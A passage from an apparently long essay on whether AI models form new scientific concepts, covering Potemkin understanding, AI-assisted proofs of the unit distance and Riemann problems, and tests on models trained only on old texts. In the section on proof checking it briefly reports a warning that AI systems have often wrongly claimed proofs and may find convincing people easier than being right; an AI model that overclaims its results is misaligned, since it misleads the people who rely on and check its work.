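The program draws an arrow for each neuron in the direction for which it fires most, with a length proportional to its firing above the baseline, and adds up the arrows. Suppose four neurons fire most for movements right, up, left and down respectively, and the intended movement is to the right, 30 degrees above the horizontal. The right and left neurons together contribute 1.73 units to the right, the up and down neurons together contribute 1 unit upwards, and the sum points at exactly 30 degrees.

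This works because the four directions are evenly spread. With two extra neurons that prefer right, the rightward total rises to about 3.46 and the sum points at only 16 degrees. Neuroscientists now believe that the preferred directions of real neurons are unevenly spread and that their firing does not follow a cosine curve. The decoder therefore reconstructs recorded movements poorly. It was still useful for nearly three decades, partly because a brain controlling a cursor in real time learns to correct for the bias.

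Chirimuuta finds that newer decoders predict better but are harder to understand. She thinks understanding is largely the skill of seeing roughly what follows from a theory without doing the exact calculation, and that a simplified, partly false model may support this skill better than an accurate one. If she is right, this is another reason training for accuracy may miss useful concepts. The Newtonian orbit model had a similar disadvantage, since it made worse long forecasts even though it represented the forces.

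But this dispute is about what people understand, and a network might have a concept that people cannot interpret. Beisbart separates the two questions and addresses only human understanding. To help people understand why something happens, a network would have to contain a correct explanation that scientists have good grounds to accept and can reason with. Scientists usually do not know whether a network contains an explanation, so they can neither justify accepting it nor reason with it. AlphaFold's opacity is therefore a good reason to deny that it explains protein folding to biologists, but only weak evidence that it has found nothing deep.

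### How far variation explains the results

The cyclone and gene experiments support the sceptics who blame models' failures on the available data. FourCastNet could forecast extreme storms in an ocean where its training data had none, as long as the data included such storms elsewhere. Training on experiments that changed genes in one cell line improved predictions for another, while adding atlases of undisturbed cells helped little. In both domains, the useful data were those in which the relevant factor had varied.

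Evo 2 fits the same account if evolution counts as a source of separate changes. The account can be checked further because Evo 2's developers, for safety reasons, left viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms out of its training data. The model then did very poorly at judging mutations in the proteins of human viruses, although these viruses use the same genetic code as the organisms it had trained on. As with the storms, much of what it had learned did not carry over to a kind of case that was absent from all its training data.

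Centaur is the exception, because its training data had plenty of deliberate variation and the model still failed to learn something as basic as the limits of human memory. The problem seems to be what training rewards, as it was with the planets.

Some of the contrast between these models may also come from how researchers tested them. They looked inside Evo 2 for concepts and found many, but they judged the cell models mainly by their predictions in new conditions and found few. The Othello and taxi studies showed the same contrast. Researchers might find more concepts in the cell models if they examined them with a sparse autoencoder. Evo 2 might look worse if they removed a whole type of gene control from its training data and tested whether it could predict the consequences.

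## Whether models can build with the concepts they hold

A pattern inside a network that responds to viral DNA is good evidence that the network has learned something, but it does not show that the network can use what it learned in new ways. Researchers can test language models more directly by asking a model to define a concept and then giving it tasks that require the concept.

### Correct definitions, wrong applications

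A teacher who wants to know whether a pupil understands what a haiku is can ask two or three questions, because people misunderstand haiku in only a few ways. Mancoridis and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, turn this into a condition. Let F be the set of all the ways people might understand a concept, f* the correct way, and S the questions in the exam. The exam works for people if

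f ∈ F and f = f* on S together imply f = f* everywhere

A model's version of the concept may not belong to F, in which case the model can pass the exam and still have the concept wrong in a way that no person would. The researchers call this Potemkin understanding, after the sham villages that Grigory Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested whether seven models could define and use 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. About 94 per cent of their definitions were correct. Each model then had to use the concepts it had defined correctly, by sorting examples from non-examples, writing its own examples, and editing a text so that it fitted the concept or stopped fitting it. The models got about 28 per cent of the sorting questions wrong, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing,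 and failed about 40 per cent of the writing and editing tasks.

In one case GPT-4o correctly explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB poem, then completed such a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked whether the word rhymed, it correctly answered no. Someone with a mistaken idea of rhyme would have said yes. The model seems to have been able to explain the rhyme scheme, write verse and judge rhymes, but without much connection between these abilities, which resembles what Kumar and colleagues call a fractured representation. Rhyme is a slightly unfair test because a language model works with pieces of text and never hears a word, but that doesn't explain the mistakes in game theory.

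All seven models date from 2024 or early 2025, so their error rates don't show how often current systems fail. But a correct definition is still weak evidence that a model can use the concept, even if it would be good evidence that a person can.

### Naming a rule that no document states

The function experiment that Demski and Benson-Tilsen argued about comes from *Connecting the Dots* (2024), in which Treutlein and colleagues further trained language models on scattered facts, none of which was informative alone. In one task, each training example gave a number x and the value f(x) for a function with a meaningless name. The researchers then asked the models to define f, with no examples in the prompt and no written reasoning before the answer. The models could often do this. They could also compute inverses. For example, if f(x) = 3x + 2, a model had to answer 4 when given 14.

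Another task gave the model only the distances between an unnamed city and known cities. One distance places the city on a circle, a second usually leaves two possible points, and a third rules one out. The model could state that the city was Paris and answer further questions about it. But this ability was unreliable, especially in smaller models and when the rules were complicated.

This goes beyond predicting the next distance in a list, and computing an inverse is a small constructive use. But the models already had the concepts of Paris and of multiplying by three. Benson-Tilsen objected that they had only attached a new label to an old idea, and later work partly supports him. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, found that in many tasks of this kind the extra training has much the same effect as adding the same list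 of numbers to the model's internal activity for every input. This pushes the model towards a general concept it already has, which then affects its answers to many kinds of other questions.

So scattered data can lead a model to the right concept among those it has. Testing whether a model can build something that people have not built requires an open problem.

### How a model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture

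In 1946 the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid is a good start. Each point in a large grid has only four neighbours at distance 1, but it has 12 at distance 5, because 3² + 4² = 5² provides eight more besides the four along the axes. If the grid shrinks to a fifth of its size, those distances become 1, and there are about 6n pairs. Other distances do better still in larger grids. Erdős reached about

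n^(1 + c / log log n)

pairs, where c is a constant. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could keep the exponent above 1 by a fixed amount. The best proven ceiling is 4/3.

In May 2026, a general-purpose reasoning model at OpenAI disproved the unit distance conjecture. It found arbitrarily large sets of n points with at least n^(1 + ε) unit distances, for a fixed ε above zero. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) gives a shorter version of the proof, followed by comments from each of the nine mathematicians who wrote the paper.

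The proof starts by treating points as complex numbers, so the point (3, 4) becomes 3 + 4i. In this number system the prime 5 splits into two factors, (2 + i)(2 − i), and dividing the first by the second gives (3 + 4i)/5, which lies at distance 1 from zero. That is one of the 12 steps on the shrunken grid. For every prime that splits, one can choose either factor, and different choices produce different unit steps. To get more steps, Erdős's method needs more and larger primes. These require a larger grid, so the number of points grows almost as fast as the number of pairs.

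The model kept the primes fixed and enlarged the number system instead, by adding further numbers such as √5 and √13. In a larger system, a suitable prime splits into f pairs of factors, where f measures the system's size, and choosing one factor from each pair gives 2^f combinations. The number of points needed also grows exponentially with f. Suppose it is A^f, and each point has about B^f unit neighbours. The number of pairs is then roughly

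A^f × B^f = n^(1 + log B / log A)

If A were 1,000 and B were 2, the exponent would be about 1.1, and it would stay there however large f became.

This could fail in two ways. Some choices of factors don't correspond to an actual number, and the points could thin out as the system grows. If either loss increased too quickly, B would fall below 1 and the gain would vanish. Both losses depend on a quantity called the root discriminant. A theorem that Golod and Shafarevich published in 1964 gives an infinite tower of ever larger number systems in which the root discriminant stays below a fixed limit, so each loss is at most a constant factor per unit of f. Letting each prime factor appear many times makes the gain larger than both losses.

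### What was new in the proof

Most of these ingredients were already in the literature. Mathematicians had used such towers to construct error-correcting codes and dense packings of spheres. The argument that counts the usable choices of factors resembles one by Ellenberg and Venkatesh. Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna had shown that a tower can have infinitely many primes that split all the way up, which is more than the proof needs. The new step was to use number systems of unlimited size for a problem about points in a plane, while keeping the primes fixed.

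There was a good reason to miss this step, though it is easy to follow in hindsight. Will Sawin, one of the nine, shows that replacing Erdős's number system with any other single system gives the same bound. Someone who tried a few would see no sign that the choice mattered, and no reason to try an infinite sequence of them. Jacob Tsimerman had briefly looked for a counterexample using number systems of limited size. He had thought of increasing the size, but found it "a very scary dynamic", because there are many ways to set up the construction and intuition is little help in choosing between them.

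Thomas Bloom adds that a mathematician would have had to know the relevant number theory and spend serious time trying to disprove something Erdős believed. In its written reasoning, the model spent most of its effort on counterexamples and ran quickly through ideas from many fields. At one point it wrote, "Number fields deserve a closer look." Once it reached the crucial idea, it worked out the details methodically.

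The nine disagree about how deep this was. Arul Shankar thinks it shows that models can have "original ingenious ideas". Melanie Matchett Wood believes the same experts would have found a counterexample if they had spent as long looking for one as they spent studying the model's proof, but they had no reason to look.

Timothy Gowers suggests a way to measure the difference. Suppose an expert needs k bits of hints to find a proof, and then t units of time to work it out. Trying every possible hint would take about 2^k attempts, so the difficulty is something like

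2^k + t

Someone without any hints could find a proof that needs 10 bits of them by trying 1,024 possibilities, but a proof that needs 40 bits would take about a trillion. Gowers thinks a short list of hints would take an expert most of the way to this proof: look for a counterexample, generalise Erdős's grid, then try larger and larger number systems with small primes. He guesses that Guth and Katz's solution of a related Erdős problem, which brought surprising new tools into geometry, would need a much longer list. He admits this is speculation, and he expects AI to soon produce proofs that nobody can explain away like this.

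The measure makes the old argument that creativity is mostly recombination more precise. A model that knows far more mathematics than any person does needs fewer hints and can try more of them. But a new concept may shorten a long list of hints for the next person, and a measure of how hard a proof was to find does not include that benefit.

Other people have already built on the proof. The version by Alon and colleagues gives an exponent of about 1 + 6 × 10⁻³⁸, barely above 1. Sawin raised it within days in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (2026). *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem* (Senger, 2026) gives Sawin's figure as 1.014114, and *Optimizing Explicit Unit-Distance Lower-Bound Certificates* (2026) continues the search for better values. Extending the idea to other problems looks harder. Sawin examined the two most obvious candidates,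 the number of different distances among n points and the unit distance problem in three dimensions, and found serious obstacles in both.

Sendhil Mullainathan, an economist and computer scientist at MIT, is a useful judge of this result because he worked on both the Potemkin study and the orbit experiments of Vafa and colleagues. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (Zhang, 2026), a Chinese newspaper's account of a feature in Nature, reports that he regards the disproof as a real conceptual advance, in which the model introduced some small new abstractions instead of finding the answer by brute force. He also thinks the model still combined ideas from the existing literature and did not make a leap like Einstein's. The nine mathematicians' comments fit this view well, since fixing the primes and letting the number system grow is a small, reusable idea.

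### Two results on the Riemann hypothesis

In October, OpenAI released 377 more results at once, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). The article highlights one that concerns a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous problem in mathematics.

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the zeta function. For large enough s this is the sum

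ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

and mathematicians extend it to nearly all complex numbers s. The places where it equals zero control how evenly the primes are spread. If β is the largest real part of any zero, the standard estimate for the number of primes up to x is wrong by at most roughly x^β. The hypothesis implies that β = 1/2, so that for x = 10²⁴ the error is around 10¹² at most. Until October nobody could rule out zeros with real parts as close to 1 as one likes. OpenAI's model proved that none lies beyond 7/8, which limits the error to around 10²¹.

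Quanta Magazine reports that the proof needed no new concepts and instead revealed hidden connections between old ones. Mathematicians had long expected such a proof to require new concepts. Alexander Dunn, whose techniques the proof uses, called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas".

Other mathematicians reused the argument almost at once. *Improved zero-free half-planes for the quasi-Riemann hypothesis* (2026) appeared within a week and keeps the original formulas but chooses better parameters. *Amplified moments and a refinement of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis* (2026) refines the bound further, and *Zero-free half-planes for Hecke L-functions over number fields and Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) extends the question to a wider family of functions. In contrast, *A conditional bound Λ ≤ 0.13963 for the de Bruijn–Newman constant* (2026) assumes the 7/8 theorem without examining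 its proof, which one can do without gaining any concept from the theorem.

People and AI systems both contributed to the reuse. OpenAI's Codex helped search for the improved bounds in the first of these papers. For *Proof of the Quasi Riemann Hypothesis using ℚ[i]* (2026), a person supplied the idea, GPT-6.1 Sol wrote the first proof, and the person then improved it.

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the full hypothesis on 20 November together with the company's model Claude. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes an earlier attempt, in August, in which a research version of Claude failed to prove the hypothesis but raised the share of zeros known to satisfy it from at least 41.6 per cent to at least 67.2 per cent.

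Alpöge released the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. It runs to 17 million lines, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026), and independent mathematicians confirmed it with several different checking programs. There was no readable version. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge's attempt to produce one passed 250,000 pages, and that Alpöge called the result an "unreadable travesty of slop".

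Readers have nevertheless worked out the outline. According to *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), a guide to the Lean code, the proof first limits a certain sum over the primes to about x^(1/2) throughout stretches of x that start arbitrarily late. A zero with real part 0.6 would add a wave of height about x^0.6 to that sum. At x = 10³⁰ the wave would reach roughly 10¹⁸, far above the limit of about 10¹⁵, so the zero cannot exist. A known symmetry pairs every zero to the left of 1/2 with one to the right, so there can be none on the left either.

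That part uses familiar methods, and the difficulty lies in proving the ceiling. Here the proof draws on established tools from several areas, including theta lifts, which convert one kind of highly symmetric function into another. The unusual part is that it chains about √x of them together. In Alpöge's telling, the plan was to imitate a proof by Sergei Stepanov of a simpler relative of the hypothesis. Stepanov's method relies on repeated zeros. A polynomial of degree d has at most d zeros, counting repeats, so if it has a zero repeated m times at each of N points, then

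N ≤ d / m

The limit on N gets tighter as the zeros repeat more often, but whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to a repeated zero. Alpöge directed the work towards a setting where a chain of theta lifts could take its place, and Claude proposed how long the chain should be.

If this substitute for repetition proves useful elsewhere, it will be a better candidate for a new concept than anything in the other two proofs, although Alpöge will share the credit with Claude. So far it is known to work only on closely related problems. The same method proved the generalised Riemann hypothesis, and *Chipping away at the Extended Riemann Hypothesis* (Cook, 2026) describes the next generalisation as the new target. By 2 December other mathematicians had simplified and explained parts of the proof. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) builds on their work to give a short derivation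 that still includes a construction with repeated theta lifts, but it leaves one essential bound unproved. Williams writes that the proof is too long and too rough for anyone to say whether its ideas will be useful in other areas.

Mathematicians are still checking a 900-page draft proof of the same theorem that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI. If it is correct, they may soon be able to compare the concepts a person introduced to reach the theorem with those in the AI proof.

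### Concepts as good as a scientist's, and as often

Benson-Tilsen's standard is that a model should match human scientists in the quality and rate of its new concepts, in a field that needs them. If a model met that standard, he would think general intelligence was much closer.

New definitions alone do not meet that standard. He points out that a short program could print thousands of definitions of the form "a space in which every subset with property P also has property Q", and a few would probably be new and useful by luck. A model that invented curvature before any person did would have impressed him, because geometers and physicists constantly use that concept to describe how a surface or a space bends. In a proof with 17 million lines of code, many definitions are probably only labels that keep the argument manageably short. The question is whether people or other models will use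 any of them for another purpose.

The results of 2026 fall short on quality so far. The unit distance proof contributed a small reusable idea, the October proof apparently contributed connections but no concepts, and it is too early to judge the November one. Benson-Tilsen has accepted that models might form some partial concepts, so Mullainathan's small abstractions would not surprise him. Bloom's assessment is similar. He thinks number theorists will now look closely at other geometry problems, but notes that the disproof brings none of the powerful new geometric tools that a proof of the conjecture would probably have required.

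It is hard to tell whether models produce new concepts at a lower rate than human mathematicians. Experts have pointed to few new concepts, if any, in a release of 377 results, but they had read only a small part of it closely, and most papers by human mathematicians don't contain a lasting concept either. The models were also working on questions that people had already asked. Daniel Litt observes that the best independent AI mathematics has come from going through whole lists of problems and solving some of them, while many mathematicians spend years developing a theory that gives rise to the problems they work on. Models that work through lists may produce few concepts because nobody has asked them to produce any.

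People still have to set up many of the problems on these lists. In September, AI solved another famous problem, whether the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid motion can break down. People had contributed by choosing where to look. Quanta Magazine traces part of the background to 2013, when Hou and Luo simulated a fluid in a cylinder and found a promising way for a related set of equations to break down.

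Concepts are also hard to judge soon after they appear, because their quality shows mainly in what people do with them over decades. The towers of number systems date from 1964, and their uses in codes, sphere packings and now plane geometry came later. Benson-Tilsen noticed something similar about angular momentum, the quantity that keeps a spinning top upright. Physicists had worked with it in detail long before they had the vector notation students now learn, so the concept did not appear at a single moment. No AI concept from 2026 has existed long enough to be judged by decades of use.

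Gowers guesses that AI will soon reach a high level at building theories, formulating definitions and asking interesting questions. The evidence against him is mostly that this has not clearly happened yet. That is a weak argument after a year in which a model solved a famous problem for the first time, in May, and the Riemann hypothesis was settled in November.

### Whether mathematics is too clean to count

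A common reply is that mathematics is a special case. Its objects have exact definitions and a computer can check its proofs, so success there may be weak evidence of what models can do with cells or economies. Williams raises the possibility that the intelligence needed to settle the Riemann hypothesis does not extend far beyond abstract fields like mathematics and coding. Models could then solve the hardest problems in mathematics but still struggle to plan a wedding.

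Cleanness and checkability are separate advantages, and they matter to different sceptics. Mathematics is clean because a problem's variables are given in its statement, and the unit distance problem, for example, has no hidden variables or noise. A mathematician can also freely change one assumption while keeping all the others, as often as needed, which the manager of the shop never did with prices and advertising. Success in mathematics is therefore little evidence against the argument that records of messy domains lack the necessary variation. Even a model that could prove the Riemann hypothesis could not separate the effects of two things that always changed together in the records.

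The other sceptics say that the learner cannot build with concepts, however good the data are. Mathematics is a fair test of that claim, because poor data cannot explain a failure there, and the evidence counts against it. Models have used concepts from number theory to construct objects that mathematicians had failed to find, and in one case had believed could not exist. The objection now has force only for new concepts, especially large ones.

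Checkability helps because wrong attempts can be discarded easily. Suppose a model's attempts at a hard proof are correct 1 per cent of the time. In 100 independent attempts, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one is correct (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), and a reliable checker can identify it. Without a checker, an expert would have to sort through about 99 wrong proofs for every correct one. Wood warns that published successes hide the many occasions when AI has wrongly claimed a proof, and that convincing people may be easier for a model than being right. In biology, each of those hundred attempts might need its own experiment. A checker can also provide feedback during training.

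But the unit distance proof does not quite fit this picture. The model produced the mathematics in a single run, in ordinary mathematical prose, and people checked it. Computer-checked versions came later. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes one with 14,831 lines of Lean code, which assumes only two older theorems without proof. Also, a checker accepts or rejects a finished proof, so the model could not have used one halfway through to learn that larger number systems deserved more effort than the other ideas it was trying. The model needed some judgement of its own about which ideas were promising, and there is no obvious reason why that kind of judgement would be limited to mathematics.

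Proof checkers can't show which concepts are worth having. Several programs accept every line of the Riemann proof, but mathematicians still don't know what they can learn from it. They will find out as biologists or economists would, by reading the proof, simplifying it and trying its ideas on other problems. The reply is therefore partly wrong. Although mathematics is unusually easy to check for truth, the depth of its concepts is not especially easy to judge, and a model that cannot distinguish deep concepts from shallow ones will have much the same trouble in number theory as in economics.

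Theoretical physics lies between mathematics and the messy domains. Its calculations are exact, but they are meant to describe something real, and physicists have to decide which quantities are worth calculating. A February 2026 roundup by Anthropic discusses a result about the scattering of gluons, the particles that hold quarks together inside protons. Physicists had found that a kind of scattering that many had assumed impossible can occur under special conditions. They had worked out the simplest cases, but the formulas soon became very long. An OpenAI model simplified them, found the pattern and proposed one short formula for any number of gluons. The physicists then used the same approach for gravitons, the hypothetical particles of gravity.

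This is a constructive use of concepts, and people have reused the result. But the physicists chose the problem and discovered that the answer was not zero, which the roundup considers the main result. The model's contribution was to find order in complicated algebra. Anthropic asks how far this pattern, in which people identify the problem and models simplify and generalise, will extend to fields whose expressions have less algebraic structure.

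Biology gives an early hint of an answer. Claude's agents found the viral enzyme system by spotting a pattern in a long string of symbols too, but they could not work out its function with any formula. That takes experiments on living viruses and bacteria.

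## Whether models trained only on old texts reach later ideas

It can take decades to find out whether a new concept is any good, so researchers can test models on concepts that have already proved useful. They can train a model only on text from before a discovery, describe the observations that puzzled scientists at the time, and see whether the model reaches the idea that eventually explained them. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed this as a test of general intelligence at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Zhang reports that the model's knowledge would stop at 1911 and it would have to come up with general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. If Zahavy is right that there were too few observations for anyone to have generalised the theory from them, a language model should fail.

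*Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) points out that telling a current model to pretend the year is 1911 does not reliably remove the influence of what it learned about later events, especially when that information is only indirectly relevant to the question. A model trained on texts about curved spacetime may favour the idea without mentioning Einstein. Researchers therefore have to train a new model from scratch, which costs much more than prompting an existing one.

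### The rules of an Einstein test

In May 2026, David Benrimoh of McGill University, David Harel of the Weizmann Institute and three colleagues published a protocol for what they call the Einstein test. Developers first hand over their system's design and training procedure. A committee then picks a breakthrough, without telling the developers in advance, and collects everything people knew before it. The system may train on this collection and consult it during the test.

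The testers tell the system which problem to work on, and try not to highlight clues whose importance became clear only later. If the system asks for an experimental result that scientists of the period had or could have obtained, experts provide it. If those scientists could not have obtained the result, the system may design its own experiment, and the experts must arrange for it to be carried out. The system passes if its theory is formally equivalent to the historical one, or better.

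With these experiments, the protocol no longer tests learning from data alone. If a system passed only after requesting three well-chosen measurements, that would give some support to the sceptics who blame gaps in the record.

To test Zahavy's claim, the collection would also have to stop before 1907. Einstein published the equivalence principle that year and returned to it in a 1911 paper. A collection that runs to 1911 and includes German physics journals would therefore contain the idea that Zahavy thinks a language model could not reach, and he thinks a model could plausibly do most of the work that remained.

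Formal equivalence is also a weaker standard than it sounds. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley tried to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, the medium that was supposed to carry light. They sent light back and forth along two perpendicular arms of equal length. If light travels through the ether at speed c and the Earth at speed v, the trip along the direction of motion should take longer than the trip across it, by a factor of

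1 / √(1 − v²/c²)

At the Earth's orbital speed, the difference is about five parts in a billion. Their apparatus should have detected this, but it did not. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* recounts that many physicists continued to believe in the ether anyway. Hendrik Lorentz proposed that objects moving through the ether become shorter in the direction of travel. If they shrink by a factor of √(1 − v²/c²), the two trips take exactly the same time.

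By 1905 Lorentz and Henri Poincaré had developed this idea into equations that predict the same measurements as special relativity. Einstein's new concept was that observers in relative motion disagree about which events happen at the same time, and that nobody's clock is the right one. A grader who compared only the equations would pass a system that had reached Lorentz's theory but not Einstein's concept because, as with the orbit models, accurate predictions don't show which concept a system used to make them.

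### A model that stops at 1900

Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a model called Machina Mirabilis, or GPT-1900, on text from before 1900 and hoped it would arrive at quantum mechanics and both theories of relativity. The model has 3.3 billion parameters and learned from about 22 billion tokens. According to Hla's notes on one version, *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, it was then trained on more physics texts, followed by examples of how to answer physics questions. In the last stage, it received experimental results that contradict nineteenth-century physics, such as the photoelectric effect and radioactive decay, and was rewarded for reasoning about why the old theories fail.

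This version scored 0.58 on Hla's physics problems, and a later one did better. The notes don't give the scoring criteria, so the answers are more informative than the score. Zhang reports that the model, when told about the photoelectric effect, once suggested that light breaks into many independent pulses. This is close to the idea of light quanta. Usually, though, the model failed, producing plausible physical language that imitated the old texts without grasping how the phenomena were related.

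The photoelectric effect shows how much the near miss left out. Light shining on a metal can knock electrons out of it. In 1905 Einstein proposed that light of frequency ν delivers its energy in units of hν, where h is Planck's constant. An electron can then leave with at most

energy = hν − W

where W is the energy it needs to escape from the metal. For sodium, W is about 2.3 electronvolts. A quantum of violet light carries about 3.1, which leaves the electron with 0.8. A quantum of red light carries only about 1.8, so red light frees no electrons however bright it is. None of this follows from the model's pulses, because they have no fixed energy and no connection with colour.

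The phrase may not have been new either. In 1897 the physicist George Stokes proposed that the recently discovered X-rays were a rapid succession of independent pulses in the ether. Many nineteenth-century writers would also have known Newton's theory that light consists of particles. A model trained on that literature could have applied an existing description to a different kind of light. That would still be a sensible guess, but a much smaller step than Einstein's.

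Hla also gave the model a lot of help. According to Zhang, Hla supplied the thought experiment about the lift, the step that Zahavy considers impossible for a language model. Even a list of puzzling observations contains hints, because physicists in 1900 had many unexplained results and did not know which ones mattered. In Gowers's terms, giving the model the right puzzle out of a thousand saves it about 10 bits of search.

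Rewards can also contain hints. The grader, whether a person or a program, has to recognise good reasoning about the photoelectric effect, and one that knows quantum mechanics may favour answers that resemble that theory. A single reward may reveal very little, but training can use many thousands. A test of discovery therefore has to reward skills that do not depend on the answer, or use different problems for training and testing.

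### How the future gets into old books

Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) built a larger model, talkie, with 13 billion parameters. They trained it on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals and patents. *Introducing talkie* suggests testing such models on inventions that came soon after the cutoff, such as Igor Sikorsky's helicopter of 1935 and the abstract computing machine Turing described in 1936.

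An early test of this kind used computer programming. The researchers showed each model a few short programs in Python, a modern programming language, and gave it 100 attempts at writing each new one. The models trained on old text did far worse than models of the same design trained on the web, although they improved slowly with size. The old-text models solved only problems that needed a single simple line or a small change to one of the examples. In one problem, talkie saw a program that encodes a message by moving every letter five places along the alphabet, and had to write one to decode it. It solved the problem by copying the first program and changing a plus sign to a minus.

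Levine and colleagues think this suggests that the model understands inverse functions. Subtraction was well known long before 1930, so the result is evidence that the model can use an old idea in an unfamiliar notation, but not yet that it can form a new one.

The text used to train talkie was supposed to end in 1930, but the model can produce facts about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. An earlier version could name the president of the United States in 1936 and some of the laws he signed. Later text can get into the training data because reprints of old books may include modern introductions and footnotes, and library records sometimes give the wrong date.

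Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, tried to measure such leaks. Their own model, TypewriterLM, has 7.24 billion parameters and was trained on 54 billion tokens of text from 1700 to 1913. They collected 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines, dated from 1700 to 2025, and first measured how many bits per byte each model needed to encode the event descriptions. A higher number means the description was harder for the model to predict. For the historical models, this number rose around the cutoff date and stayed higher afterwards, while for a modern model it stayed nearly flat.

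Surprise alone cannot rule out a few leaks, so the researchers also asked the models to explain 1,744 of the events. Gemini, a modern model, graded the answers. The table shows the share of events for which each model could add something correct, even if it got the year wrong.

| Model | Text ends | Events before the cutoff | Events after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hla's GPT-1900 | 1900 | 13.5% | 0.2% |
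| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 20.3% | 0.6% |
| talkie | 1930 | 53.3% | 0.9% |

The last column is only weak reassurance, because these models also fail to recall most of what their training text covers. TypewriterLM could explain only 20.3 per cent of the events before its cutoff, and 0.6 per cent of those after it. If it recalls leaked events at the same rate as earlier ones, its answers suggest that about 3 per cent of the later events appear somewhere in its training text (0.6/20.3). The real share could be higher, because a leaked event probably appears in fewer documents and is harder to recall. A stronger model trained on the same text would recall more of the leaks.

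Luo and colleagues traced their model's knowledge of the 1964 Civil Rights Act to a series that began before 1913 and continued long afterwards. The library's records dated the series by its start, so the later volumes passed the filter. This kind of leak is a particular problem for tests of scientific discovery because scientific journals are also long-running series. The *Philosophical Magazine*, for example, began in 1798 and still publishes physics today.

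A few leaked facts about politics would hardly affect a physics test, but a single clear article on relativity could invalidate it. Questions about historical events are a poor way to detect such an article. Searching the text for telltale words would help, though scanning errors can hide a word like "Einstein".

### What the failures can show

The models given these tests are very weak. Luo and colleagues gave several of them multiple-choice questions from school science exams, where guessing would get about 25 per cent right. On the harder set, GPT-1900 got 23.9 per cent before its special training in physics, while Qwen3-4B, a modern model only slightly larger, got 51.6 per cent. GPT-1900 can also handle only 2,048 tokens, so the question and all of its reasoning have to fit into roughly 1,500 words. Its failure to invent quantum mechanics is therefore almost no evidence about whether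 a language model could.

Some of the weakness comes from the wording of the tests. Luo and colleagues took everyday questions that needed no modern knowledge and rewrote them in the style of the 1800s. GPT-1900's score rose from 32.3 to 36.0 per cent, while Qwen's fell from 66.2 to 54.0. Describing the photoelectric effect in twenty-first-century English may therefore make the puzzle harder for a model trained on old texts than it was for physicists at the time.

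Poor scans do more damage. In controlled experiments by Levine and colleagues, models trained on ordinary machine transcriptions of old text performed only 30 per cent as well as models trained on human transcriptions with the same amount of computing. Simple cleaning raised this to 70 per cent. Newer transcription programs make fewer errors but sometimes insert modern facts into the text.

The supply of old text is also limited. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022. Today's leading models train on far more, and nobody can write more text from before 1931, so historical models will remain far behind them unless training methods make better use of the same text.

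Sceptics have a good answer to this excuse. On Patel's figures, GPT-1900 trained on about 110 times as many tokens as a person hears and reads before adulthood, and talkie on 1,300 times as many. Einstein needed far less text. But this is Benson-Tilsen's argument that language models learn inefficiently, and the failed tests add little to it. They do not show whether an inefficient learner would reach later ideas with enough text.

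It is also unclear how often a capable mind should pass such a test. Thousands of trained physicists had access to the same journals as Einstein in 1905, and nearly all of them failed to find special relativity. A model that fails once has done no worse than they did. It would be fairer to run many copies of a model on many problems of varying difficulty, and compare the success rate with how many people reached each idea and how long they took.

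Modern models also help to train the historical ones. Levine and colleagues used Claude to judge talkie's answers while they taught it to hold a conversation. Its average mark for following instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5, but a smaller version trained this way answered in numbered lists like those on a modern website. Luo and colleagues were stricter, accepting an answer into the training examples only if all its words came from a particular old document or a short list of words like "the" and "this". A modern model still wrote the first thousand questions to go with those answers, and people then checked them.

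This stage probably leaks style more than physics. It still makes the source of an ability harder to identify, since the model could have learned a habit of reasoning step by step from Claude. Mathematics might offer a cleaner way to teach reasoning. A proof checker restricted to the mathematics of 1900 could reward a model for correct deductions without revealing anything about light or gravity.

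### What a success would show

If a model trained on clean text from before 1907 proposed the equivalence principle without hints and worked out its consequences, Zahavy's claim that language models are structurally incapable of such a step would be false. That result would also make it much harder to argue that a model can use only concepts that people have already put into words.

Such a success would be weaker evidence about whether data alone can teach deep concepts. The old texts contain the work of people like Newton and Maxwell, who had already decided that mass, charge and field were the quantities to think about. A model that got from those texts to relativity would have built on centuries of human concepts, as Einstein did. Physics is also a tidy domain, where experimenters had varied one thing at a time for generations, so a model that rediscovered relativity might still fail to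 learn deep concepts from messier data such as a cell atlas.

Some discoveries were also close at hand. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace arrived at natural selection independently, and several people came close to special relativity. When two or more people reach an idea within a few years, the existing literature probably contained much of what they needed, so a model's success would be less surprising. Natural selection would still be a useful test, because biology in 1858 was messy and the idea explained a vast number of facts that naturalists had recorded without understanding them.

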